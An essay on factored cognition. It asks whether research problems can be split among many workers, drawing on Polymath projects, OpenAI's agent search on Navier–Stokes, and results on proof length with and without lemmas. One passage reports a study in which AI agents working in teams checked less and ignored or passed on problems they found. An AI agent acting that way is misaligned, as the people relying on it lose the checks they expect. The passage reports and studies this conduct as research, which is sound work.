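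Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had predicted poor results before anyone played the relay. He estimated that a puzzle he could solve in about five hours would take a relay more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. On a 45-minute puzzle, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the notes, work out the answer and explain it to the others. A participant later told Wentworth that, much as Shah had predicted, the notes were mostly useless and one person ignored them and solved the problem in a single turn. Because that person solved it independently, the success isn't evidence that the group could divide the problem.

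But Shah didn't think the result was much evidence about AI workers. Identical copies of a system trained for the task would have fewer conflicting aims than people in an organisation. Designers could develop an elaborate procedure for working together and give it to every copy, whereas in a company each employee has to learn it. Trees of AI workers could also be far larger than any company. Shah also said he would have been much more hopeful about the relay if each person had had 30 minutes.

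Wentworth found the point about procedures convincing, and said people should therefore test practised procedures on human workers now. He doubted that larger groups would help, because organisations seem to coordinate worse as they grow. He also doubted that conflicting aims were the main difficulty, because he had worked at startups where about 20 people basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

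The relay can't settle this disagreement, because its participants had very short turns and no practised procedure. Language models now provide some evidence on identical workers. DOLORES gives subtasks to copies of itself, but using identical workers wasn't enough for it to do well. It also needed examples of good decompositions, which are a little like the practised procedures Shah had in mind.

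### A wheel that improved without an explanation

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in which people used a shared record to improve a wheel they didn't understand. Participants tried to make the wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each person had five tries, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels became faster over chains of five people, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

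In another version, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. This had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the centre and where the wheel's balance point is at the start. Most theories covered only one of these factors, and people who received such a theory explored fewer possibilities. Written explanations in a relay could also lead people to explore less if they are wrong or incomplete.

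A chain of people can improve the wheel much more easily than a Project Euler program. Every arrangement of the wheel has a speed, so a person can keep the faster one without knowing why it is faster. The Project Euler website only accepts or rejects a final answer, so the 41 players had no score from which they could learn that their program was one line away from working.

### The first Polymath project

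In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem that doesn't naturally split into many subtasks. He invited readers to try, and this became the first Polymath project. Participants could read and answer all of one another's comments, which gave them a shared record, but they had no fixed division of the work.

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) compares to playing tic-tac-toe alone and trying to lose. On the ordinary board, a player can leave one diagonal empty and mark the other six squares without completing a line. By the theorem, if the board has enough dimensions, a player who marks even one cell in a thousand must complete a line. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but only from a proof that used advanced tools from another field, and Gowers wanted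 a more elementary one.

Gowers at first hoped only to prove an important special case of the theorem by a particular method, or to learn why the method failed. Within six weeks he announced a probable solution. Nielsen (2009) reports in *The Polymath project* that the group found a proof of the full theorem by a different approach. The group had therefore changed his plan as well as working through it.

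According to Gowers, a mathematician can spend weeks or months on an idea that another expert would immediately recognise as a dead end. In a public discussion, that expert can say so the same day. This benefit comes from having a variety of people read the record, so workers who see only their own subquestions would lose it.

The collaboration was smaller than Gowers had hoped. Nielsen counted 23 people who had made notable mathematical contributions, but six professional mathematicians did most of the work. Gowers had expected many people to make small contributions, and had not realised that even a small contribution required understanding the big picture. In *On scaling up the Polymath project*, Nielsen adds that as more people join a conversation, everyone spends more time following it and less time on the problem. He thought the project was already near its limit. Open-source programmers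 can avoid much of this because they only have to read the current code, and sometimes only a small part of it, whereas newcomers to Polymath had to read much of the earlier discussion.

Participation in later projects was similarly uneven. In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021) studied five projects that led to published papers and had between 57 and 199 contributors each. In four, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. In the other, the most active 20% wrote that share.

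Occasional contributors may still have mattered more than you would expect from the number of posts they wrote. Gargiulo and colleagues looked for posts whose mathematical terms differed from those in recent posts but resembled those in later ones. In three projects, the most active group wrote more of these posts than expected, but in another, occasional contributors did. This measure can detect a change of subject, but not whether the change helped. The most active members also posted more on days when more occasional contributors took part, perhaps because exciting progress attracted both.

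Groups did better on problems with known solutions. In the "mini-polymaths", participants worked together on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and solved every one within 48 hours. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) describes one problem that 27 people solved in 74 minutes with 174 comments. Some of the research projects stalled. The fourth aimed to find a faster method for locating prime numbers and achieved only a modest partial result, and the seventh ran into obstacles nobody could overcome.

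Kloumann, Tan and colleagues found in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* that a few people dominated the research discussions more than the Olympiad ones. They also tested whether a program could pick out comments participants had marked as highlights. The program did better than chance and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, but picking out highlights was harder than telling research comments from Olympiad ones. A manager deciding which line of work deserves more effort would face a similar difficulty.

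### A production line for prime gaps

The eighth Polymath project did divide its problem. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. This was the first such limit anyone had proved, and the project set out to lower it. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects accounts by the participants, who published under a shared pen name.

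Zhang's proof uses lists of whole numbers such as 0, 2, 6. A list is suitable if, for every prime p, its members miss at least one of the remainders on division by p. The list 0, 2, 4 fails because its members leave all three remainders on division by 3, so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. Zhang proved that for any suitable list with enough members, there are infinitely many numbers n for which adding n to each member gives at least two primes. Those primes can't be further apart than the list's smallest and largest members. Zhang needed lists of 3.5 million numbers, which gave him the limit of 70 million.

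Five groups formed around the parts of this argument. Two improved different estimates of how evenly primes are distributed, and a third combined them. A fourth used the result to find how short a list could be, and a fifth looked for the narrowest suitable list of that length. When one group made progress, it passed its result to the next, and for several weeks the limit fell almost daily. The fifth group needed only the length from the fourth, so its problem was essentially self-contained, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT could join it without being an expert in this area of number theory. The groups eventually reduced the length to 632 and the limit to 4,680. Their first complete paper was 163 pages long, but nobody had to absorb all its contents during the research.

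This is a real division of a research problem, with short messages between the parts, but Zhang's finished proof had already shown what the parts were. Software developers also often have to wait before they can see how to divide their work. *How to partition teams to move fast?* quotes advice not to divide a program too early, because good places to divide it emerge only once some of the code exists.

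The production line also depended on people who understood more than one part. Terence Tao, who led the project, wrote detailed explanations of Zhang's argument and opened separate discussions for different parts of it. Sutherland attributed the project's success partly to Tao's ability to see the whole picture. Another participant, Emmanuel Kowalski, checked the entire paper line by line and found only one minor mathematical mistake, although the journal's referees later found a few more. Kowalski warned that a paper written this way without a strong leader could have serious errors, because the people who wrote each section might not fully understand the other sections.

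In October 2013, while the group was preparing its paper, James Maynard announced a limit of 700, which he soon lowered to 600. He had been working alone and had returned to ideas from several months earlier. His argument didn't need the new estimates of how evenly primes are distributed, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's proof and the project's work. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. The five groups had steadily improved the parts of Zhang's proof, but none had the task of asking whether a different proof could do without some of them. Maynard then joined the project, and together they lowered the limit to 246.

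## What have large teams of AI agents discovered, and who chose their direction?

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and they found the proof in 88 hours. An agent is a running copy of a language model that can use tools and take many steps without a person's help. Like the participants in the first Polymath project, these agents could read and answer one another's messages. But people at OpenAI chose the problems and moved agents from one to another as results came in.

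The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and solving any one of them is enough. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Versions C and D require a case where the flow breaks down under a smooth outside force, one that never changes abruptly.

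### How the search moved

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the search began after staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the institute's open problems and a few others. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

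Each group of agents received a version of a problem statement. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups got versions A and B and others got C and D. Splitting the problem this way takes no insight, since the official statement lists the versions. The split also protects against a wrong guess. In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can blow up with no outside force, one of the results in Tao (2026), *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At least one of A and B is therefore false, and any agents trying to prove it were bound to fail, but they didn't delay the groups working on C and D.

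OpenAI's staff also gave the agents some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a flow obeying these equations can blow up even without an outside force. The result surprised the staff, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Clay problems, and gave them the Euler solution to read.

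Starting with an easier version is the kind of general advice that also helped with the matrix exercise. Deciding what to do after the Euler result was harder, because success on one problem changed the chances of success on another. Weitzman had found no simple rule for such cases. People at OpenAI who could see every group's results made this decision.

The staff encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. During the search, the staff also replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

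While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Divided equally among 10,000 agents, that would be 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, roughly as much text as 100 novels. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

OpenAI has not explained how the agents within a group divided their work, how long each agent kept its memory, or how a group decided to abandon an approach. Its account also omits the wording of the prompts, how many groups there were and how many people steered them. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit argued that mathematicians should demand to know which agents and training data OpenAI used, what prompts it gave them and when. He thought this information would help others use the same methods and help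 settle questions of priority.

These gaps matter for factored cognition. The published figures don't show whether a group of 10,000 agents worked like a tree, with one agent setting subquestions for others, or like a crowd, with every agent attempting the whole problem and borrowing good ideas.

### A core, a ring and some pulses

The finished proof does have parts, and they show how much a worker would have needed to know to ask for them. In words, the Navier–Stokes equations are:

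acceleration of the fluid + effect of pressure − effect of viscosity = outside force

A solver can therefore choose a flow first, work out the left-hand side and call the result the force. Any flow that doesn't compress the fluid then satisfies the equations automatically. The difficulty, as *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains, is to choose a flow that blows up while the force it requires stays smooth. The proof builds one from these pieces:

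- In the core, fluid spirals in towards an axis and flows out along it. The core shrinks and speeds up. When the time left before the blowup falls by a factor of a million, the speed grows about a thousandfold. The volume shrinks so fast that the core's energy still falls to roughly a thousandth.
- Far from the axis, the fluid simply circles, more slowly at greater distances. This part needs no outside force.
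- In the ring between them, the two flows don't fit together. Holding them in place would take a force that becomes infinite at the moment of the blowup.
- Small waves, or pulses, in the ring grow by taking energy from the surrounding flow. They carry momentum from place to place, and this cancels the infinite part of the force.
- Further corrections remove the errors that remain.

Someone could assign "find pulses that cancel this force" as a subquestion only after deciding to combine a core, a ring and an outer flow. The pieces also depend on each other. A perfectly symmetrical core would leave the pulses too little to draw on near its middle plane, so the proof uses a slightly lopsided one. A worker designing the core alone would have had no reason to make it lopsided. This is the problem Simon warned about with solving parts one by one, and messages between agents are an obvious way to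 deal with it.

The Euler proof splits into more regular stages. *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* starts with a smooth "parent" flow and adds a small wave, which the parent amplifies. This produces a "child" flow whose velocity changes more steeply, and which becomes the parent for the next stage. The problem is the same at every stage, so in principle a new worker could take over after each one. But someone first has to find out which properties a child must inherit for the next stage to work. The proof needs, among other things, a limit on the pressure and a suitable direction for the wave.

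### Where the approach came from

These agents built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing, which uses an outside force to make fluids blow up. Scientific American notes that most experts left the force out when they wrote down the problem because they assumed it made no difference to whether a flow could blow up.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the pair's method as an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution, that together produce a blowup. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. The remaining problem was to make the force smooth. Tao (2026) explains on Mastodon that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower parts of the flow amplify until it dominates.

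Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, using several companies' language models. Progress was slow until August 2026, when they obtained a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) presents their results as building on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Here people chose the direction from published research, and the models helped them pursue it.

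It is harder to say whether OpenAI's agents found their own direction. The rumour that started the effort turned out to concern Buckmaster and Alpöge. As far as OpenAI has said, it contained no mathematics, but a report that a problem has been solved is still a reason to spend more on it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster recalls OpenAI agreeing that it sent its first prompt after information about the pair's work had reached the company. The two men had also been putting their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer, though he made no accusation.

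OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. At first it thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports a denial that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could have influenced the system. OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ, and that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, needs no outside force.

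The published research is a more likely source than the private drafts, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine says that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's Euler paper cites them and acknowledges that they also used one layer of rotating fluid to amplify a smaller one. An early copy of the Navier–Stokes paper does not name them in its account of previous work. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, says that the paper does cite them, so OpenAI may have revised it.

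However, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does more than apply the old method with more computation. Its blowup comes from a shrinking core, with pulses that repair the force, whereas in the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the cascade of layers produces the blowup. The agents probably had a general direction from the literature but still had to find the arrangement of parts that made the proof work.

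### Long-lived and talkative workers

The Navier–Stokes search weakens the objection's premise that people explore with heuristics they can't put into words. Groups passed on their findings as text, in the Euler solution and the Codex summaries, and the successful group used them. If the useful lessons of exploration could never be written down, this text should have helped very little. But OpenAI did not report a comparison with groups that received no summaries, so it is unknown how much the summaries helped.

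The search is also strong evidence that exploration on this scale doesn't have to take place in one mind over many years. It is much weaker evidence that isolated workers with 15 minutes each could do the same, because the agents exchanged millions of messages, and an average agent may have written more than a person could in years. OpenAI's search differed from Ought's relay in almost every way, including the ability of the workers, so we can't tell from it which difference mattered most.

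Alpöge and Claude divided the work differently in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So for much of the project, a mathematician with years of training chose the direction and could keep the whole problem in view from one day to the next, which is the kind of continuity that the objection says research needs.

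By the end of the project, Claude was ahead of the person who had been guiding it, which is evidence against the belief that only an experienced person can sense where a proof should go. It isn't clear from Alpöge's remark whether one long session or many separate copies did this work, and someone designing a tree of short-lived workers would need to know that.

### One agent or many, with the same budget

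A single copy of a model writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens, so OpenAI saved a great deal of time by using thousands of copies at once. This may or may not have reduced the total work. Finding out would require comparing one agent with a team on the same total budget.

On a much smaller scale, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 180 combinations in all, using models from three companies and keeping the tools and token budgets the same. In some teams the agents worked independently. In others they reported to a coordinator, talked directly to each other, or did both.

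The results depended strongly on the task. In financial analysis, where different agents can look into revenue, costs and competitors separately, teams with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. In web research, teams whose members talked to each other scored about 9% higher than a single agent, while teams with a coordinator scored about the same. In a test of planning how to craft items in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent. Each crafting step changes which materials are left, so an agent can't plan its part without knowing what the others have done. Messages between agents also used tokens that a single agent could have used for planning.

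Gandhi and colleagues found that delegation helped a lot on a different crafting test, but they had first trained their model to delegate. A team of untrained agents may do badly on a task that it could learn to divide. Shah made the same point about practised procedures.

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams of agents helped less, and sometimes did harm, once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This gives some reason to expect the largest gains on hard problems, but even the hard tasks were far smaller than a research problem, and the models were from 2025. The largest gain came on financial questions, where the objection has least force because an analyst could list the parts before starting. Teams did clearly worse than a single agent on tasks where each step depended on the last. Results for web research, the closest of the three to exploration, fell in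 between.

### Leaving the checking to someone else

Kim and colleagues also found that, by their measure, agents working independently amplified errors about 17-fold compared with a single agent, while a coordinator limited this to about fourfold. Without a coordinator, nobody compared one agent's work with another's before it went into the final answer.

Adding agents who could check doesn't guarantee that any of them will. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of agents can act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and when they came across a problem, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

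Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as the safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team. Both remedies make it clear whose job it is to look for problems. In a tree of subquestions, a worker could easily assume that whoever asked the question will check the answer, while the asker assumes the worker already has. The tree could assign the checking as a separate subquestion, but a worker who sees only one answer can't notice that it conflicts with another. Some checkers would need to see several parts of the task together, as Kowalski did with the prime-gaps paper.

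## What does a new lemma, definition or construction add to a proof?

The angles of a triangle add up to 180°. To prove this for a triangle with corners A, B and C, people usually begin by drawing a line through C parallel to AB.

- On one side of C, the new line makes an angle with CA that equals the angle at A, because a line that crosses two parallels makes the same angle with both.
- On the other side, it makes an angle with CB that equals the angle at B, for the same reason.
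- These two angles and the angle at C fit together along the new line, so they add up to 180°.

Each step is easy to check, but the theorem doesn't mention a parallel line. The line is an auxiliary construction, an object that the solver adds to the problem. The stretched vector in the matrix exercise and the pulses in the Navier–Stokes proof were also auxiliary constructions. Mathematicians can sometimes calculate exactly how much an addition like this shortens a proof, by comparing the shortest proof that uses it with the shortest proof that doesn't.

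In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya called anything a solver brings in to help an auxiliary element, whether it is a line, an unknown or another theorem. He thought people often have a reason for choosing one. Suppose a student wants the longest diagonal of a box that measures 3 by 4 by 12. She knows Pythagoras's theorem, but the figure contains no right-angled triangle with that diagonal as a side, so she draws the diagonal of the 3-by-4 base to make one. The theorem gives 5 for the new line, and then √(5² + 12²) = 13 for the diagonal of the box.

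The parallel line has a similar explanation, since a theorem about parallels lets the solver copy an angle from one place to another. A solver who can't think of the line could still ask which known theorems compare angles, and what the figure would need before one of them applied. This is only a heuristic, because many theorems might be relevant and most lines through a triangle are useless.

### Proofs with and without lemmas

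A lemma is an intermediate statement that someone proves on the way to a theorem. In 1935 the logician Gerhard Gentzen made the use of lemmas into a formal rule, the cut rule. In its simplest form, it has two requirements:

- The premises prove a lemma P.
- The premises and P together prove the conclusion.

The rule then lets us derive the conclusion from the premises alone, without P. The post *how to eliminate cut* explains Gentzen's more general version in the same way.

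Gentzen studied first-order logic, which can express "and", "or", "not", "if", "for every object" and "there is an object", but not "for every set of objects". His rules other than cut only build larger statements from smaller ones, so a proof without cuts contains only pieces of its premises and conclusion, with particular objects filled in. Someone who wants to prove "A and B" without cuts can look for a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove "if A, then B", she can assume A and try to prove B. Her subquestions come from the problem, and there are only a few of them, although she may still have to choose which object to fill in. With cuts, the next subquestion can be any statement.

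Gentzen also proved that lemmas are never strictly necessary. His procedure, cut elimination, turns any proof with cuts into a proof without them, but the new proof may be far longer. For example, suppose that a property D holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number x it also holds for x + 1. To show that D holds for 1,024, a person could take 1,024 steps of 1. She could also prove a series of lemmas:

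- If D holds for any number x, it holds for x + 1. This is a premise.
- Using that twice, if D holds for any x, it holds for x + 2.
- Using the new lemma twice, if D holds for any x, it holds for x + 4.

After ten doublings she has a lemma for x + 1,024, and she applies it to 0. A hundred doublings would take her to 2^100, which nobody could reach in steps of 1. To eliminate the lemmas, she would have to copy each lemma's proof into every place that uses it. Each lemma's proof uses the previous lemma twice, so the number of copies doubles at every level until the proof contains all 1,024 steps again.

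A tree of workers can lose the same advantage. If the worker at the top asks how to get from 0 to 512 and then from 512 to 1,024, each question keeps splitting in two until more than a thousand workers each take one step. If she asks whether adding 512 always preserves D, she needs only one answer, which she can use twice. This more general question is no harder here, but it is not one of the original question's parts.

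Lemmas about more complicated properties shorten proofs even more. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found sequences of theorems that have short proofs with cuts, but whose shortest proofs without cuts grow like a tower of 2s. A tower of four 2s is 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536. A tower of five is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. For a property like D and a tower of eight, the logician Harvey Friedman estimated that a proof with lemmas would take about ten pages, and that a proof without them would not fit into the solar system (quoted in Heck 2022, *Explosion and Cut Required*).

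All these savings depend on reusing the same statement. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) studies graphs of how formulas influence each other in short proofs about very large numbers. These graphs must contain loops, and removing the loops lengthens the proofs by more than any fixed number of exponentials can describe.

### Boolos's curious inference

In some cases even ordinary lemmas don't help enough. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the philosopher George Boolos gave five premises about a function f and a property D:

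1. f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. D holds for 1.
5. If D holds for x, it holds for x + 1.

The conclusion is that D holds for f(5, 5). The third premise makes each row of the function grow much faster than the row before:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| n = 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
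| n = 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| n = 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A person can see at once that the conclusion follows. Whatever f(5, 5) is, counting up from 1 eventually reaches it, and D holds at every step. But *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) reports Boolos's estimate that a first-order derivation needs at least as many symbols as the last number in the table, f(4, 4). His estimate was for a standard system that permits lemmas, so first-order lemmas can't make the proof short enough to write down.

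Boolos's short proof uses second-order logic, which also allows statements about all sets of objects. It first defines a set as inductive if it contains 1, and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. It then defines N as the set of everything that belongs to every inductive set.

- For any x in N, f(1, x) is in N. The row begins with 2, and each later value is two more than the last.
- If row n of the function stays inside N, so does row n + 1. It begins with 2, and by the third premise, each later value comes from applying row n to the value before it, which is already in N.
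- Using this four times takes the proof from row 1 to row 5, so f(5, 5) is in N.
- The objects with property D form an inductive set, by the last two premises. They therefore include everything in N, and in particular f(5, 5).

Ketland notes that the derivation fills less than a page. In *Boolos Curious Inference*, he later divided it into fourteen lemmas, and a proof program verified each one quickly. Fourteen workers could have verified one lemma each, but only after somebody had defined N. The premises describe a function and a property, and none mentions a smallest set.

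### Three pigeons and two holes

Definitions can shorten proofs as much as lemmas can, in far more ordinary problems. In one of Ketland's examples, 100 people in a room all live on a street of 99 houses, each in exactly one house, so at least two of them must share a house. This is a case of the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Ketland estimated that a proof without numbers, sets or functions probably needs more than 100 million symbols, although non-mathematicians told him that such inferences are obvious.

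Computer scientists have studied the pigeonhole principle in a simpler system called resolution. It works with clauses, which are lists of possibilities of which at least one must be true, such as "pigeon A is in hole 1, or pigeon A is in hole 2". Its only rule is to derive "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P, or R". To prove the principle, a program assumes that the pigeons do fit and derives new clauses until it reaches a contradiction.

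In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle must grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Computability and Complexity*, explain this as a failure to count. A person compares the number of pigeons with the number of holes, but each clause in a resolution proof can only list particular pigeons in particular holes.

In 1966 Grigori Tseitin proposed extended resolution, which allows a proof to introduce new variables as abbreviations for longer formulas. As *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) explains, the proof can then refer to a formula many times without writing it out again. In 1976 the computer scientist Stephen Cook found abbreviations that allow a short proof of the pigeonhole principle.

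The smallest interesting case has pigeons A, B and C and holes 1 and 2. Cook's method introduces two new variables:

- A′ means that A is in hole 1, or that A is in hole 2 and C is in hole 1.
- B′ means that B is in hole 1, or that B is in hole 2 and C is in hole 1.

In *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022) give a simple interpretation of A′ and B′, which otherwise look arbitrary. They remove pigeon C and hole 2, and move any pigeon that was in hole 2 to the hole C left. A′ means that A is in hole 1 after the move, and B′ means the same for B.

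A′ and B′ must both be true. If A isn't in hole 1, it is in hole 2, so C has to be in hole 1 and A can take its place. The same goes for B. But A′ and B′ can't both be true. If A started in hole 1, neither B nor C did, so B′ is false. If A started in hole 2 and C in hole 1, there was no hole for B, so B′ is false again. Two pigeons would have to share one hole, which is impossible.

With more pigeons, the proof repeats the move until one hole is left. For 100 holes, Cook's method takes 26,169,100 clauses. Grosof and colleagues kept his variables, added others to state more briefly that no two pigeons share a hole, and needed 2,456,527 clauses, only about five times as many as in the problem. They also tried two leading programs that search for this kind of proof without adding such variables. Beyond about ten holes, the programs' proofs became far longer than Cook's and kept growing exponentially.

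Whether a proof needs new variables depends on the rules of the proof system. Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, showed that the principle has proofs of moderate length without new variables in a system where each line can be any formula rather than a simple list of possibilities. So Haken's theorem shows a weakness of resolution, and doesn't show that everyone who proves the principle has to invent a concept.

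### A chessboard without colours

Covering a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners are removed has been a standard test problem for proof programs since the 1960s. In the usual formal version, each variable stands for a place where a domino could lie, and the clauses require exactly one domino to cover each square. Heule, Kiesl and Biere point out in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* that this version contains no colours. A program must invent them before it can use the colour argument.

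Dantchev and Riis proved in *“Planar” tautologies, hard for Resolution* that resolution proofs of the puzzle grow exponentially with the side length of the board, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy had conjectured 35 years earlier. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) report in *Apply All, Prove Once* that a leading solver produced a proof with more than 65 million clauses for a 20-by-20 board.

New variables shorten this proof too. Bryant and colleagues use them to keep a running count from left to right. For each column, they count the dominoes that stick out into the next column, adding 1 if the domino's left half is on a white square and 2 if it is on a black one, and keep the remainder after dividing the total by 3. The first column's remainder is always 2, and every later column has to pass on the same remainder. But no domino can stick out of the last column, so its remainder must be 0,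 which is a contradiction. The variables reintroduce the colours in a form that a program can check one column at a time.

With these counters, a proof of a million clauses is enough for a 140 by 140 board. Neighbouring columns all require nearly the same reasoning, so Bryant and colleagues then stated it as a lemma about a strip of columns, proved it once and reused it across the board. A million clauses were then enough for a 318 by 318 board, and for a 384 by 384 board when they divided the strips into tiles. For boards of about that size and above, the tiled proof is shorter than the statement of the problem.

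A short proof is also possible without colours or new variables. Heule, Kiesl and Biere used a system in which a prover may rule out an arrangement if any solution containing it could be changed into one without it. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, fill the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. Any covering with the horizontal pair could therefore be changed into one with the vertical pair, so the prover can rule out the horizontal pair everywhere. After it has ruled out this pattern and one other, an ordinary solver finishes quickly. The 20-by-20 board then takes 7,598 steps.

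Heule and colleagues first noticed this argument while studying proofs that one of their own programs had produced, in which a few unusually short clauses stood out. They concluded that programs should look for short arguments of their own instead of imitating human ones. A tree of workers in factored cognition may therefore not have to find the same idea that a person would.

### Definitions that come out of failed proofs

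In these examples, somebody found the right definition and the theorem stayed the same. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos described cases where people discover what they are trying to prove while working on the proof. His main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

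The book takes the form of a classroom discussion that begins with a proof by the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

- Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface out flat. V − E + F should now be 1.
- Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays the same.
- Remove the triangles one by one from the outside, which also leaves the sum unchanged. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

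Then a student proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some students want to protect the formula by declaring that this is not a real polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring, and preferred to ask which step of the proof had failed. Here the first step fails, because the surface still has two separate parts after losing an outer face and can't be stretched flat in one piece. The class turns that step into a definition, calling a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat after losing a face, and restricts the theorem to simple polyhedra.

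The second step fails for a cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top face, because one face is a ring, and a diagonal across a ring doesn't always divide it in two. For this solid, vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, rather than 2. So the theorem needs a second condition, about the faces. Lakatos called such ideas proof-generated concepts. Someone who had read only Euler's formula would have had little reason to define a solid by whether it can be stretched flat.

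Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* is good support for the claim that people learn the structure of a problem by exploring it. But many people did the exploring. The students in the book stand in for mathematicians who criticised each other's work in print over more than a century, and Lakatos identifies them in footnotes. Much of the work also consists of small questions. Once somebody has proposed the hollow cube, a worker can count its corners or try each step of Cauchy's proof on it in a few minutes. Proposing the hollow cube is harder to assign, and Lakatos gave no procedure for it.

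### Long proofs and hard searches

The results about proof length show that a problem's own statement may not contain the ideas needed for a feasible proof. If workers could ask only about parts of the question they were given, a tree of any realistic size would fail on Boolos's inference. Workers need to be able to ask about sets, moves or colours that the question never mentions.

However, these theorems measure how long a proof must be without the missing idea, which is a poor guide to how hard the idea is to find. A page with room for 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 symbols can hold 10^4,000 different texts. Nobody could search them all, but the number is much smaller than a tower of five 2s. Checking every possible page until one contained the second-order proof would be far quicker than writing out Boolos's inference in first-order logic.

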